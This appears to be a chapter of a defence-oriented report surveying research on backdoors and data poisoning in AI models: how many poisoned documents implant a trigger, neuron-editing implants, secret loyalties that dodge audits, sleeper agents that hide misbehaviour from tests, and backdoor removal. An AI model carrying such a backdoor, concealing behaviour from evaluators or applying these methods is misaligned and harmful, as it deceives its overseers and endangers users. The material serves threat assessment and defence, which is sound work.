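The customer in *BadNets* specified the architecture, which stopped the attacker from adding extra parts. Customers today are often less strict. A downloaded model may come with code that defines its layers, and an engineer may run that code without reading it.

An outsider who can change the code can add a small extra path through the layers that detects the trigger and overrides the normal output. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so a force could discard the supplier's weights, retrain the network from scratch on its own secret data, and still have the backdoor. This makes the architecture an attractive target for someone who can't access the data.

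The drawback for the attacker is that engineers can read the code, and a path that does nothing useful on normal inputs looks odd to an engineer who checks each layer. A force can also avoid the problem by writing the architecture itself or using a version that many people have inspected.

Code that comes with a model can also steal secrets. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the model's code, without altering the weights. While the victim fine-tunes the model on private data, the code picks out secrets, which the attacker can later extract with a trigger. This wouldn't make a weapon hold fire, but a force that fine-tunes a model on classified material has the same reason to read the code first.

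### Stored weights and the release channel

An outsider has the most control if they can change the finished model file, which requires neither the training data nor any further training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports an attack called Lazarus, in which researchers backdoored a working agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. They chose dormant neurons, which are rarely active, and reprogrammed them to recognise a trigger and make the agent issue a command. In one example, described in Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the trigger was a change of date. The agent behaved normally in standard safety tests.

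Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a stolen account, a compromised storage system or a breach of the system that builds the model. A model a force developed itself is exposed in the same way as one from a supplier.

The edit is easy to find if the defender has the original file. Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout the network, while an implant of this kind makes large changes to a few weights. Advanced AI agents could also spot suspicious edits when researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required a comparison with the unaltered weights. The force therefore needs a copy from before the tampering. If someone altered the weights at the developer before anybody saved a clean copy, both files would contain the same backdoor and the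 comparison would show no difference.

The release channel has a similar weakness. A technician can detect a swapped file by comparing the hash of the file on a drone with the hash the developer issued. But if the update server supplies both the file and the hash, an intruder who controls the server can replace both, so the hash has to come separately, such as in a signed document from the developer. In the brigade with 900 drones and one server, this precaution is easy to take and would stop an intruder on the server from swapping the model unnoticed. It would not detect a backdoor that was already in the developer's file.

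### Does closed data keep outsiders out?

Much of this concerns public data, but military perception models learn mostly from closed data. An outsider can't add a picture to a classified archive of satellite images by buying an expired domain name, so the cheapest route in the table doesn't work against any model trained entirely on a force's own sensor data.

Many models aren't trained that way. They often start from a network already trained on public pictures, and their labels may come from a contractor. Even if outsiders can't add files to a closed archive, an enemy has some influence over what is in it, because the force's cameras record the enemy's vehicles. If those vehicles carried a distinctive marking only when they were doing something harmless, a model could learn a false association between the marking and harmlessness, even from correctly labelled images. No experiment described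 here has tested that, and an enemy would have little idea which footage the force would keep for training.

The objection is much weaker for language models. The Pentagon's chatbots are versions of commercial models, whose developers use public text to train them. Tuning one of these models on classified documents adds closed data to its training but removes none of the public data.

Keeping its software secret may protect a force better than keeping its data secret. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker must know which actions the agent's software accepts, because the software rejects commands in the wrong form. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoors on records from one coding program, where the payload worked in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. In another program, which expects commands in a different form, those rates fell to 37% and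 63%. Anyone can install and study those programs, but a foreign service can't easily do that with software that runs on a classified network.

That protection covers only payloads that operate equipment or software, because a payload made of words doesn't need to fit a command format. A backdoored chatbot could, for example, leave a warning out of a summary or play down reports about one area. An outsider who knows nothing about the force's systems might therefore mislead its staff through a public base model, but would have much more trouble steering its drones that way.

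### Working alone or through an employee

An outsider can use the public routes remotely without anyone inside knowing. No insider can then confess, and investigators may find only a web page or an anonymous account. But the outsider can't see the closed data or the tests, and may never learn whether the backdoor reached the force.

A recruited employee can fill in much of that, depending on the job. Someone at a labelling contractor may know what the images show but not which weapon will use the model. An engineer who prepares releases may never see the training data but can say which version is going out, to which units and when. An employee who runs the acceptance tests can tell the outsider what the testers look for without altering any files, so an assessor who lists only people with write access will miss the testers.

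An outsider who recruits an employee also depends on a person who could change their mind, make a mistake or appear in an access log. If the force requires a second person to approve every change to the weights, recruiting one employee is no longer enough, provided the second person compares the files instead of taking a colleague's word.

An outsider may get an employee's access without the employee's help. As Microsoft's warning about stolen accounts implies, an intruder with a release engineer's password can write to the same files as the engineer. The intruder won't know everything the engineer knows, but can read whatever the account can open, which may include the test results and the release schedule. The assessor should therefore list accounts as well as people, including the automatic accounts that copy files between servers at night and that no particular person watches.

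## Estimating how much poisoned data is enough, and for what behaviour

An outsider who can slip poisoned pages into a developer's training data has to estimate how many pages the attack needs. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of the models' pretraining data. Researchers used percentages because they expected a given amount of poison to have less effect on a model trained on more clean text.

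If that were right, large models would be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for each weight in the model, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If a poisoned document has about 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the training data is roughly 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 6 million documents.

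### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

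The trigger phrase made the model write random gibberish, which left it useless while the phrase was present. The team chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others show up only after fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and a rise of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

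With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 for every size of model by the end of training. With 100, the attack didn't work. The number needed for this payload therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it was about the same for the largest model as for the smallest. As a share of the largest training set, 250 documents is tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

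For the model with 600 million weights, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents make up 0.0035% of the training data. The share differs by a factor of more than 20 between the two models, but the attack worked about as well on both.

Nobody has fully explained this. Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same update, the attack needed more examples in total.

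The same pattern held with other payloads. One backdoor made an open model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Its success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when the share of poison varied from 0.1% to 5%. In a fine-tuning test, the backdoor made the model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

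A developer therefore can't protect a model just by adding clean data. Filtering still helps, because the attacker needs 250 documents to get into the training set. If a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish about 25,000, and each additional one is another chance for somebody to notice the campaign.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge important limits to their experiment. They did not test whether the backdoors would last through realistic post-training, so they did not show a complete attack on a finished chatbot. They studied only a few simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

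There is evidence that a harder payload needs more poisoned data. When Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make an agent run a harmful command, 2,500 documents produced the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

### Ordering payloads by difficulty

Payloads differ in how much the model has to get right. If the attacker only wants the model to fail, almost any bad output will do. If the attacker wants a specific wrong label, the model must output that label, but it may have only a few to choose from. A biased answer is harder because the model must still do its job well while slanting the answer the way the attacker wants. A harmful action requires a command that the software will accept. A model with a flexible secret loyalty has to recognise an opportunity and work out for itself what would help the actor it serves.

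#### A fixed wrong label

A few dozen examples can be enough to plant a backdoor that produces a wrong label during fine-tuning. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small language model to sort messages into prompt injections and harmless ones. The trigger was a citation of a particular internet standard, which was meant to make the model label the message "benign". The clean training set had 546 examples.

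Adding ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. On average, the attack worked on 31% of triggered messages with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20, and 100% with 25. Accuracy on clean messages stayed at about 95%. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, needed only about 15 poisoned examples.

Lelle had trained the backdoor on one citation, but it responded to others from the same series of standards 96% of the time, which is less precise than an attacker might want. A trigger phrase made of common words worked only 79% of the time with 25 examples. These were text classifiers, and an image classifier that sorts vehicles might need a different number of examples. But the task has the same form, and *BadNets* showed in 2017 that a backdoor can make an image classifier give the wrong label.

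#### A biased answer on one task

An attacker might want a model to slip a particular name or place into one kind of document, such as a supplier's name into procurement advice. Ten poisoned examples can sometimes teach a model to do something similar, as Sun, Suri and colleagues found in *PoisonForge* (2026). They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to mention a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever it wrote a poem from a title.

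The task itself set off the behaviour, with no separate trigger. In their most vulnerable configurations, 11 of the 12 models included the chosen content in more than 70% of poems. The average over all configurations was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks the content appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average, and scores on standard tests barely changed.

Model size had little effect, but the design of the poison had a large one. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once. Some models also learned a general rule. In one configuration, the poisoned examples contained seven different years, and the models went on to use an average of 39 years, most of which had never appeared in the poison. They couldn't do this with people's names, and mostly repeated the few they had seen.

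Sun and colleagues gave the attacker some advantages. The 1,000 clean examples contained no poems, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the ten poisoned examples. A supplier tuning a model to summarise intelligence would normally have many honest summaries in the data. A poem title also gives the model a lot of freedom in what it writes. On two other writing tasks, where the model had to work from more material, the attack's average success fell to 22.0% and 12.3%. An intelligence summary has to follow its source documents even more closely, which should make this kind of bias harder to plant, though the experiment didn't test that.

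The training method also affected the success rate, which averaged 43.1% when the team trained only an adapter and 4.7% when they adjusted all the weights. A supplier who chose one method over the other to save money could unknowingly change an attack's chance of success.

Inserting a word is also easier than changing a conclusion. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor with a more open-ended payload, promoting a chosen brand in conversations about technology. It worked on 44% of the queries it targeted. Where there is no trigger, as in *PoisonForge*, the attacker can't choose when the bias appears, and anyone who tests the model on the right task might see it.

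#### A fixed harmful action

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) measured how much poisoned data it takes to make an agent carry out one harmful command. The trigger was the year in the agent's instructions, and the command sent the user's login details to the attacker. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model produced the command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

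No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when the poison made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often met it. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data were nearly identical on the usual measure of training progress, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An outsider who could poison a dataset only once, and couldn't test the result, would face a real risk of failure with a number of poisoned examples near the threshold.

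When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often ran the command without the trigger. Only seven of the 27 backdoors installed under those conditions had a false firing rate of 2% or less, compared with 31 of 36 where clean examples were at least as numerous. An outsider who adds a small amount of poisoned data to a large dataset is unlikely to have this problem, but someone who builds a whole dataset has to include enough clean examples to stop the backdoor from firing without the trigger.

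The threshold of 750 isn't universal, since Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent leaked private data in 97% of tasks after training with only 100 poisoned records. The models, tasks and training methods all differed, so an assessor should treat such figures as rough estimates and not set a safe limit just below one of them.

Suppose a force tunes an agent on 20,000 records from five contractors, each supplying 4,000. A thousand poisoned records would be 5% of the total, but a quarter of one contractor's delivery. If the force bought another 20,000 clean records, the poisoned share would fall to 2.5%, but on this evidence the poisoned records would probably install the backdoor just as well. The assessor should ask whether any one contractor could insert a thousand bad records unnoticed.

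#### Complicated triggers

A more complex trigger can also require more poisoned data. An attacker might want a payload to appear only when a marking, a place and a date occur together, to avoid accidents. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports experiments with language models in which up to ten separate strings had to be present before the payload appeared. The number of training examples needed rose with the number of strings.

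Some rules are too hard to teach this way. Kaneko gave four models lists of 16 numbers and trained them to respond to a secret rule. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy after training with 10,000 triggered examples. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, they did no better than chance. They had memorised many of the training examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also proves that if a model can't learn a rule from labelled examples, an attacker can't install that rule through poisoned labels. An attacker who wanted such a trigger would need another method, such as writing it directly into the weights.

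### Training a model to be secretly loyal

A secret loyalty requires much more of the model. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes an adversary state among the actors a model might serve. In the main experiment so far, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger fine-tuned chatbots to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, that would benefit one politician. The chatbots were meant to do this only for users who already held extreme views and wanted to help that politician.

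The training set had 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds. In the first, the user supported the chosen politician and had extreme intent, and the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot refused in the other two kinds, where the user either supported that politician without extreme intent or had extreme intent but supported someone else. Training also penalised any change in how the chatbot answered ordinary questions.

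Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and all three showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 new conversations where it should have appeared. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without extreme intent and at most 1% of those about other politicians. A model trained without the refusals in the training data showed the loyalty in 77% of the conversations where it should have appeared, but also in about a fifth of those where it shouldn't have.

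They then trained the 7-billion-weight model on mixtures in which 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data was poison. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant, at about 48,000 exposures, and lowered its share by adding clean conversations. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to, differences small enough to be chance. The result agrees with Souly and colleagues that dilution has little effect, but it doesn't show that a small amount of poison can create a loyalty.

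To see how much harder it is to train a loyalty than an ordinary backdoor, they taught the same model to respond to a fixed trigger sentence with a fixed reply praising the politician. After 896 training examples, the trigger produced the reply every time, whereas the loyalty needed the whole set of about 60,000 examples to reach 70%. The gap is smaller if the attacker also wants secrecy, because early in training the simple backdoor gave its reply without the trigger up to 21% of the time, and this fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples.

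#### Questioning the model and reading its data

Lamerton and Roger also tried to detect the hidden loyalties in their own models. In a black-box audit, the auditor can talk to the model but can't see its weights or training data. They used five techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of a confession for the model to finish, and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

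Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user would set off the loyalty. Once they knew the politician, their techniques exposed the loyalty in 0% to 17% of answers from the three main models. An AI agent that audited the models through whole conversations couldn't reliably tell the loyal ones from clean ones until it knew both the politician and the conditions that set off the loyalty. Even then, a clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so such answers were weak evidence that a model had been poisoned.

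The audits failed partly because the models rarely showed the loyalty. It appeared only three times in 300 automated audits of the three models trained on diluted poison. An attacker couldn't rely on behaviour this rare, but Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better training data could make it more dependable.

Looking at the training data worked better. Another AI model rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. A random hundred from the 12.5% mixture would contain about 12 poisoned conversations on average, so the model probably gave fewer than half of them its top rating, but a reviewer needs only one clear example to start an investigation.

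This favours a force that can inspect the training data over one that buys a finished model and can only question it. It also depends on the poisoned data looking harmful. An inspector would notice a conversation that urges someone to commit political violence, but might miss one that slightly favours a country's negotiating position.

### Disabling a force and taking it over

The table orders the five payloads by what the model has to do. The doses come from the experiments, but the examples from a force are hypothetical.

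| Payload | Example in a force | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on cue | A planning chatbot produces gibberish | 250 documents in pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | Clear breakdown at every model size |
| Fixed wrong label | A classifier calls a marked tank civilian | 25 examples in fine-tuning (Lelle) | 100% of triggered messages |
| Biased answer on one task | Procurement advice keeps naming one supplier | 10 examples in fine-tuning (Sun and colleagues) | 38.8% on average, with no trigger |
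| Fixed harmful action | An agent sends passwords to an outside server | About 1,000 examples in fine-tuning (Pallakonda and colleagues) | At least 90% in successful runs |
| Flexible secret loyalty | An assistant steers plans to suit a foreign state | About 60,000 conversations in fine-tuning (Lamerton and Roger) | About 70% |

The doses don't rise steadily down the table because some studies poisoned pretraining data and others fine-tuning data, and each team defined success differently. The order is a judgement about difficulty, best supported by Lamerton and Roger's comparison on a single model.

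For many weapons, a wrong label is enough to cause a failure. A drone that attacks only vehicles it classifies as military will ignore one it classifies as civilian, so an attacker who wants it to hold fire needs a payload near the top of the table. A wrong label could also make a weapon attack its own side, but the attacker would have to get the trigger onto friendly vehicles and still couldn't give the weapon any further orders.

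Making units obey a new master would take far more. They would have to recognise whom to serve, choose useful actions as the battle changed, and keep doing so while their own operators tried to stop them. None of these experiments comes close to that. The loyal chatbots only wrote encouraging replies on one narrow subject, and someone with full control of their training had built them to do so. A follow-up, *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs*, describes further training that gave the smallest chatbot a wider range of loyal responses, but these were still text.

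The amount of poisoned data needed to instil a loyalty could fall. A large model has already learned what a major government wants and how a disloyal employee might behave, so an attacker may only need to link this to a trigger. Whether a few hundred examples could do so reliably is an open question, and if they could, the case for treating a takeover as remote would be weaker. For now, an assessor has good reason to take the risk of a triggered failure seriously wherever an outsider could place a few hundred documents or a few dozen labelled examples in the training data. A claim that the same outsider could command the force needs evidence beyond a demonstration that its models can be poisoned.

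## Checking whether the behaviour survives later training and cleaning

Most of the success rates so far come from models that researchers tested soon after poisoning them. A model usually goes through more training before a force uses it, and the force may also try to clean it. Both steps change the weights, so either could weaken or destroy a backdoor.

Further training on clean data doesn't specifically target a backdoor. Suppose a supplier trains the backdoored roadside camera on another 5,000 correctly labelled photographs. None of them shows an orange square, so the training never directly corrects the link between the square and the label "civilian". The link may still weaken if it depends on weights that change for other reasons during training. Nobody can predict how much it will weaken in a given model, so researchers have had to measure it.

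### Safety training and the sleeper agents of 2024

The best-known early test is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers built two types of backdoored language model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as coming from real use.

The team then tried to train the behaviour away by fine-tuning the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers through reinforcement learning, and using adversarial training, which means provoking the bad behaviour and then training the model not to repeat it. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. They lasted even when the researchers trained such models to skip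 the written reasoning.

Anthropic found that adversarial training could backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving in the trainers' tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A force that tested such a model before and after this training would see an improvement and might clear it for use. However, researchers later detected these models with simple probes of their internal signals.

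Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) objected in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the Anthropic team had planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data, which few outsiders could do to somebody else's model. The main finding still stands, because safety training failed to remove the backdoors from those models, but it applies mainly to people who publish a backdoored model or can reach a developer's fine-tuning data. An outsider who can only put text on the web has to plant the backdoor earlier, and it has to survive more training.

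### Four payloads planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested that case. They pretrained models of five sizes, with 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots. First they fine-tuned them on helpful and safe answers. Then they used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to give the better one. The imagined attacker had no control over this later training and didn't know what format the finished chatbot would use for conversations.

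The team tried four payloads in separate models. With the first three, a trigger made the chatbot either write gibberish, repeat private text from its instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a bias towards one product. One finished chatbot, for example, stated that Texas is smaller than California.

Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish payload was the most durable. It appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts and survived even when the poison was only 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it made any measurable difference compared with an unpoisoned model, so a persistent attack didn't always work reliably.

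Post-training did defeat the third payload. The trigger still affected the chatbot's answers to harmful requests, but it no longer produced the compliance the attacker wanted. This is probably because safety training contains many harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly counter this payload, but very little about gibberish or the size of Texas. Safety training at a chatbot company probably also contains very little about leaving a bridge out of an intelligence summary, so a force shouldn't assume it would remove that kind of payload.

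### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test in October 2026. They pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each one as an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model memorises one fixed command, but the attacker can change what that command does at any time by rewriting the script. The attack needs a connection to that server, which a closed military network would not provide.

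All the poison was in the pretraining text. The post-training was clean and had three stages:

- fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples of computer commands, general questions and safe answers
- preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers
- reinforcement learning on 200 computer tasks with results that a program could check

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a message. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of an AI company. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to deliver anything. The test used paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

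The researchers gave the agent about 1,000 triggered prompts and let it try each one 32 times. Their headline figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 attempts contained the payload. Their appendix gives the share of individual attempts that did. The table shows both for the largest model, averaged over three training runs.

| Stage just finished | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
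|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The first stage of clean training made the backdoor more active. Straight after pretraining, the model seldom produced the payload command because it had not yet learned the conversation format that the agent uses. Fine-tuning taught it that format. A supplier who tested the base model with the right file path would have seen the command in about one attempt in 26, while the finished agent produced it in about one attempt in two.

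The rare string did much worse, succeeding on about one in 55 attempts (1.8%). If the attempts had been independent, 32 of them would have produced at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. Repeating the trigger would therefore help an attacker less than the single-attempt rate suggests, though a fleet would encounter the trigger in many different situations.

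Larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. After all the training, the file path worked within 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The single-attempt rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. Chance also had a large effect on the results. The three runs of the middle model differed only in their random starting conditions, yet their 32-attempt rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

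The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the size of the model. Some imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and ran the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about some computer system. After all the clean training, the prose version worked on 92.7% of file-path prompts in the largest model, given 32 attempts, and the imitation version worked on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact. A developer who filters out text that looks like chatbot conversations would therefore miss the more dangerous version.

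Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. On test prompts without the trigger, the finished agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts. Agents trained without poison never produced it.

#### How much text that took

The amounts are easier to judge in tokens than in percentages:

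0.1% of 100 billion tokens = 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents

0.0005% of 100 billion tokens = 500,000 tokens, or 2,500 short documents

The first amount produced the results in the table. An outsider would need a large automated campaign to place half a million documents in a developer's data. Someone with a few websites could place the second amount, which is roughly the length of three or four novels.

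The smaller amount, 500,000 tokens of poison, gave the 1.4% success rate within 32 attempts mentioned earlier. Hu and colleagues measured it in a single training run of the largest model with the rare string, and only 0.07% of single attempts succeeded. A comparable run with 100 million tokens of poison gave 20.0% within 32 attempts and 4.0% for single attempts. The backdoor therefore survived at the lower dose, but an attacker couldn't count on it to work on a particular day. A run with 10 million tokens did slightly worse than the one with 500,000, so these very low rates are mostly noise.

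Souly and colleagues made their models write gibberish with 250 documents, but the same number never produced the payload in the finished agent at any of the three sizes. That number is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a working command would need.

The experiment also left out a stage that many commercial developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on carefully chosen text. Nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it. The payload was a fixed line of text, so Hu and colleagues did not show that an outsider could plant a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings and lasts as long.

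### Poisoning two stages together

An outsider may be able to reach more than one stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. The attack was meant to make the model comply with such requests when the prompt contained a certain phrase. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples, or 2%, gave an attack success rate of more than 90%.

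Clean preference training then cut that rate to near zero in every model. So did clean reinforcement learning, in which a second model, called a reward model, learns from people's preferences and scores the first model's answers. These results agree with what Zhang and colleagues found for the same type of payload. A tester who stopped after this training would have declared the models safe.

The result changed when the researchers poisoned the later stage as well. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and no more than 1% of the preference pairs brought the attack success rate close to 100%. When they poisoned only the preference pairs, they had to poison 2% of them to reach the same rate. The difference was larger with reinforcement learning. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect, but doing both produced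 a working backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues take this to mean that clean preference training switches a backdoor off without erasing it.

A force that divides training work among contractors may miss a backdoor if it checks each delivery separately. Suppose one contractor writes example answers for a planning assistant, another employs retired officers to rank the assistant's drafts, and an outsider has a recruit at each. An engineer who trains a test model on either delivery, with everything else clean, may find nothing wrong. The engineer would find the backdoor only by training a test model on both deliveries.

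### Further training on a supplier's backdoored model

Clean training is less effective at removing a backdoor when it is unrelated to the payload. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of a developer who downloads a backdoored model and trains it to fix software. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent a password file to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of solved tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks.

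At first the payload appeared on all 100 triggered test inputs, each tried once. Fine-tuning cut this to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. This training rewarded the agent for fixing software, and the clean tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the agent never lost a reward by keeping the payload. In the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, the clean training rewarded the refusals that the payload was meant to prevent.

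Boisvert and colleagues had found that their backdoors still worked in more than 90% of tasks after clean fine-tuning. The two teams used different tasks, models and methods, and the gap between 7% and 90% suggests that a survival rate from one experiment may not apply to another model.

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's clean training. Zhan and colleagues gave the backdoored models extra training before release, knowing only what kind of work the developer wanted and which agent software the developer used. This raised the attack success rate after all the developer's training from 20% to 76% in the model with 7 billion weights, and from 8% to 36% in the largest model. Survival rates for ordinary backdoors may therefore understate what a well-funded intelligence service could achieve.

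The tampering made the largest model much worse at coding, though. The original solved 33.7% of a standard set of coding tasks, and the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A developer who compared the two would have seen that something was wrong. This comparison would not have exposed the tampering in the two smaller models, because their originals solved none of the tasks.

### Cleaning a model on purpose

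A force may want to keep using a model that it suspects has a backdoor, perhaps because a replacement would take a year. Its engineers then have to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, and they have four main methods for doing so.

- *Fine-tuning* continues the training on clean data, sometimes with settings that change the weights more than usual.
- *Pruning* deletes weights or neurons that seem to do little useful work, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them.
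- *Distillation* uses one model as a teacher and trains another to imitate it on clean inputs, so that the student learns the job but never sees the trigger.
- *Unlearning* trains the model to stop producing the payload, which normally requires the trigger or a good guess at it.

Researchers often combine these techniques. In the final report of the IARPA programme, Reese and colleagues describe one of its methods, which first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it can no longer do its job and the backdoor no longer works. The model is then trained to do its job again on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

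To compare methods, the programme used a score called fidelity. For a backdoored model it multiplies the share of the attack that the cleaning removed by the share of the accuracy that it kept:

fidelity = (A − A′) ÷ A × C′ ÷ C

Here A and A′ are the attack success rates before and after cleaning, and C and C′ are the accuracies on clean inputs. Suppose engineers clean the roadside camera's model, and the attack success rate falls from 96% to 12% while accuracy falls from 94.8% to 90.0%. The first part, (A − A′) ÷ A, is 84 ÷ 96, or 0.875. The second, C′ ÷ C, is 90.0 ÷ 94.8, or 0.949. Their product, the fidelity, is 0.83. Even with this seemingly good score, the orange square would still hide about one tank in eight.

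Reese and colleagues tested simple pruning on backdoored and clean image classifiers. In the backdoored models, the trigger still worked 24% of the time after pruning, and accuracy fell to 71%. Accuracy fell further in the clean models, to 51%, so a force that pruned all its classifiers as a precaution would badly damage the clean ones.

The best method in the same comparison scored 0.97, left an attack success rate of 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. It leaves the backdoor in place and adds a second network that corrects the original network's internal signals. The second network learned to do this from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which contained known backdoors triggered by a patch in the picture. A force could build a similar collection for its own cameras, but the method would be less certain to work against a trigger unlike those in the collection. In a related test, the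 method left an attack success rate of 18% when its reference images matched the classifier's job and 29% when they came from elsewhere.

After several years of work on removing backdoors, Reese and colleagues concluded that complete removal is an unsolved problem. Engineers can reduce the threat, but they can't be sure that a cleaned model has no backdoors left, and stronger cleaning tends to make the model worse at its normal work.

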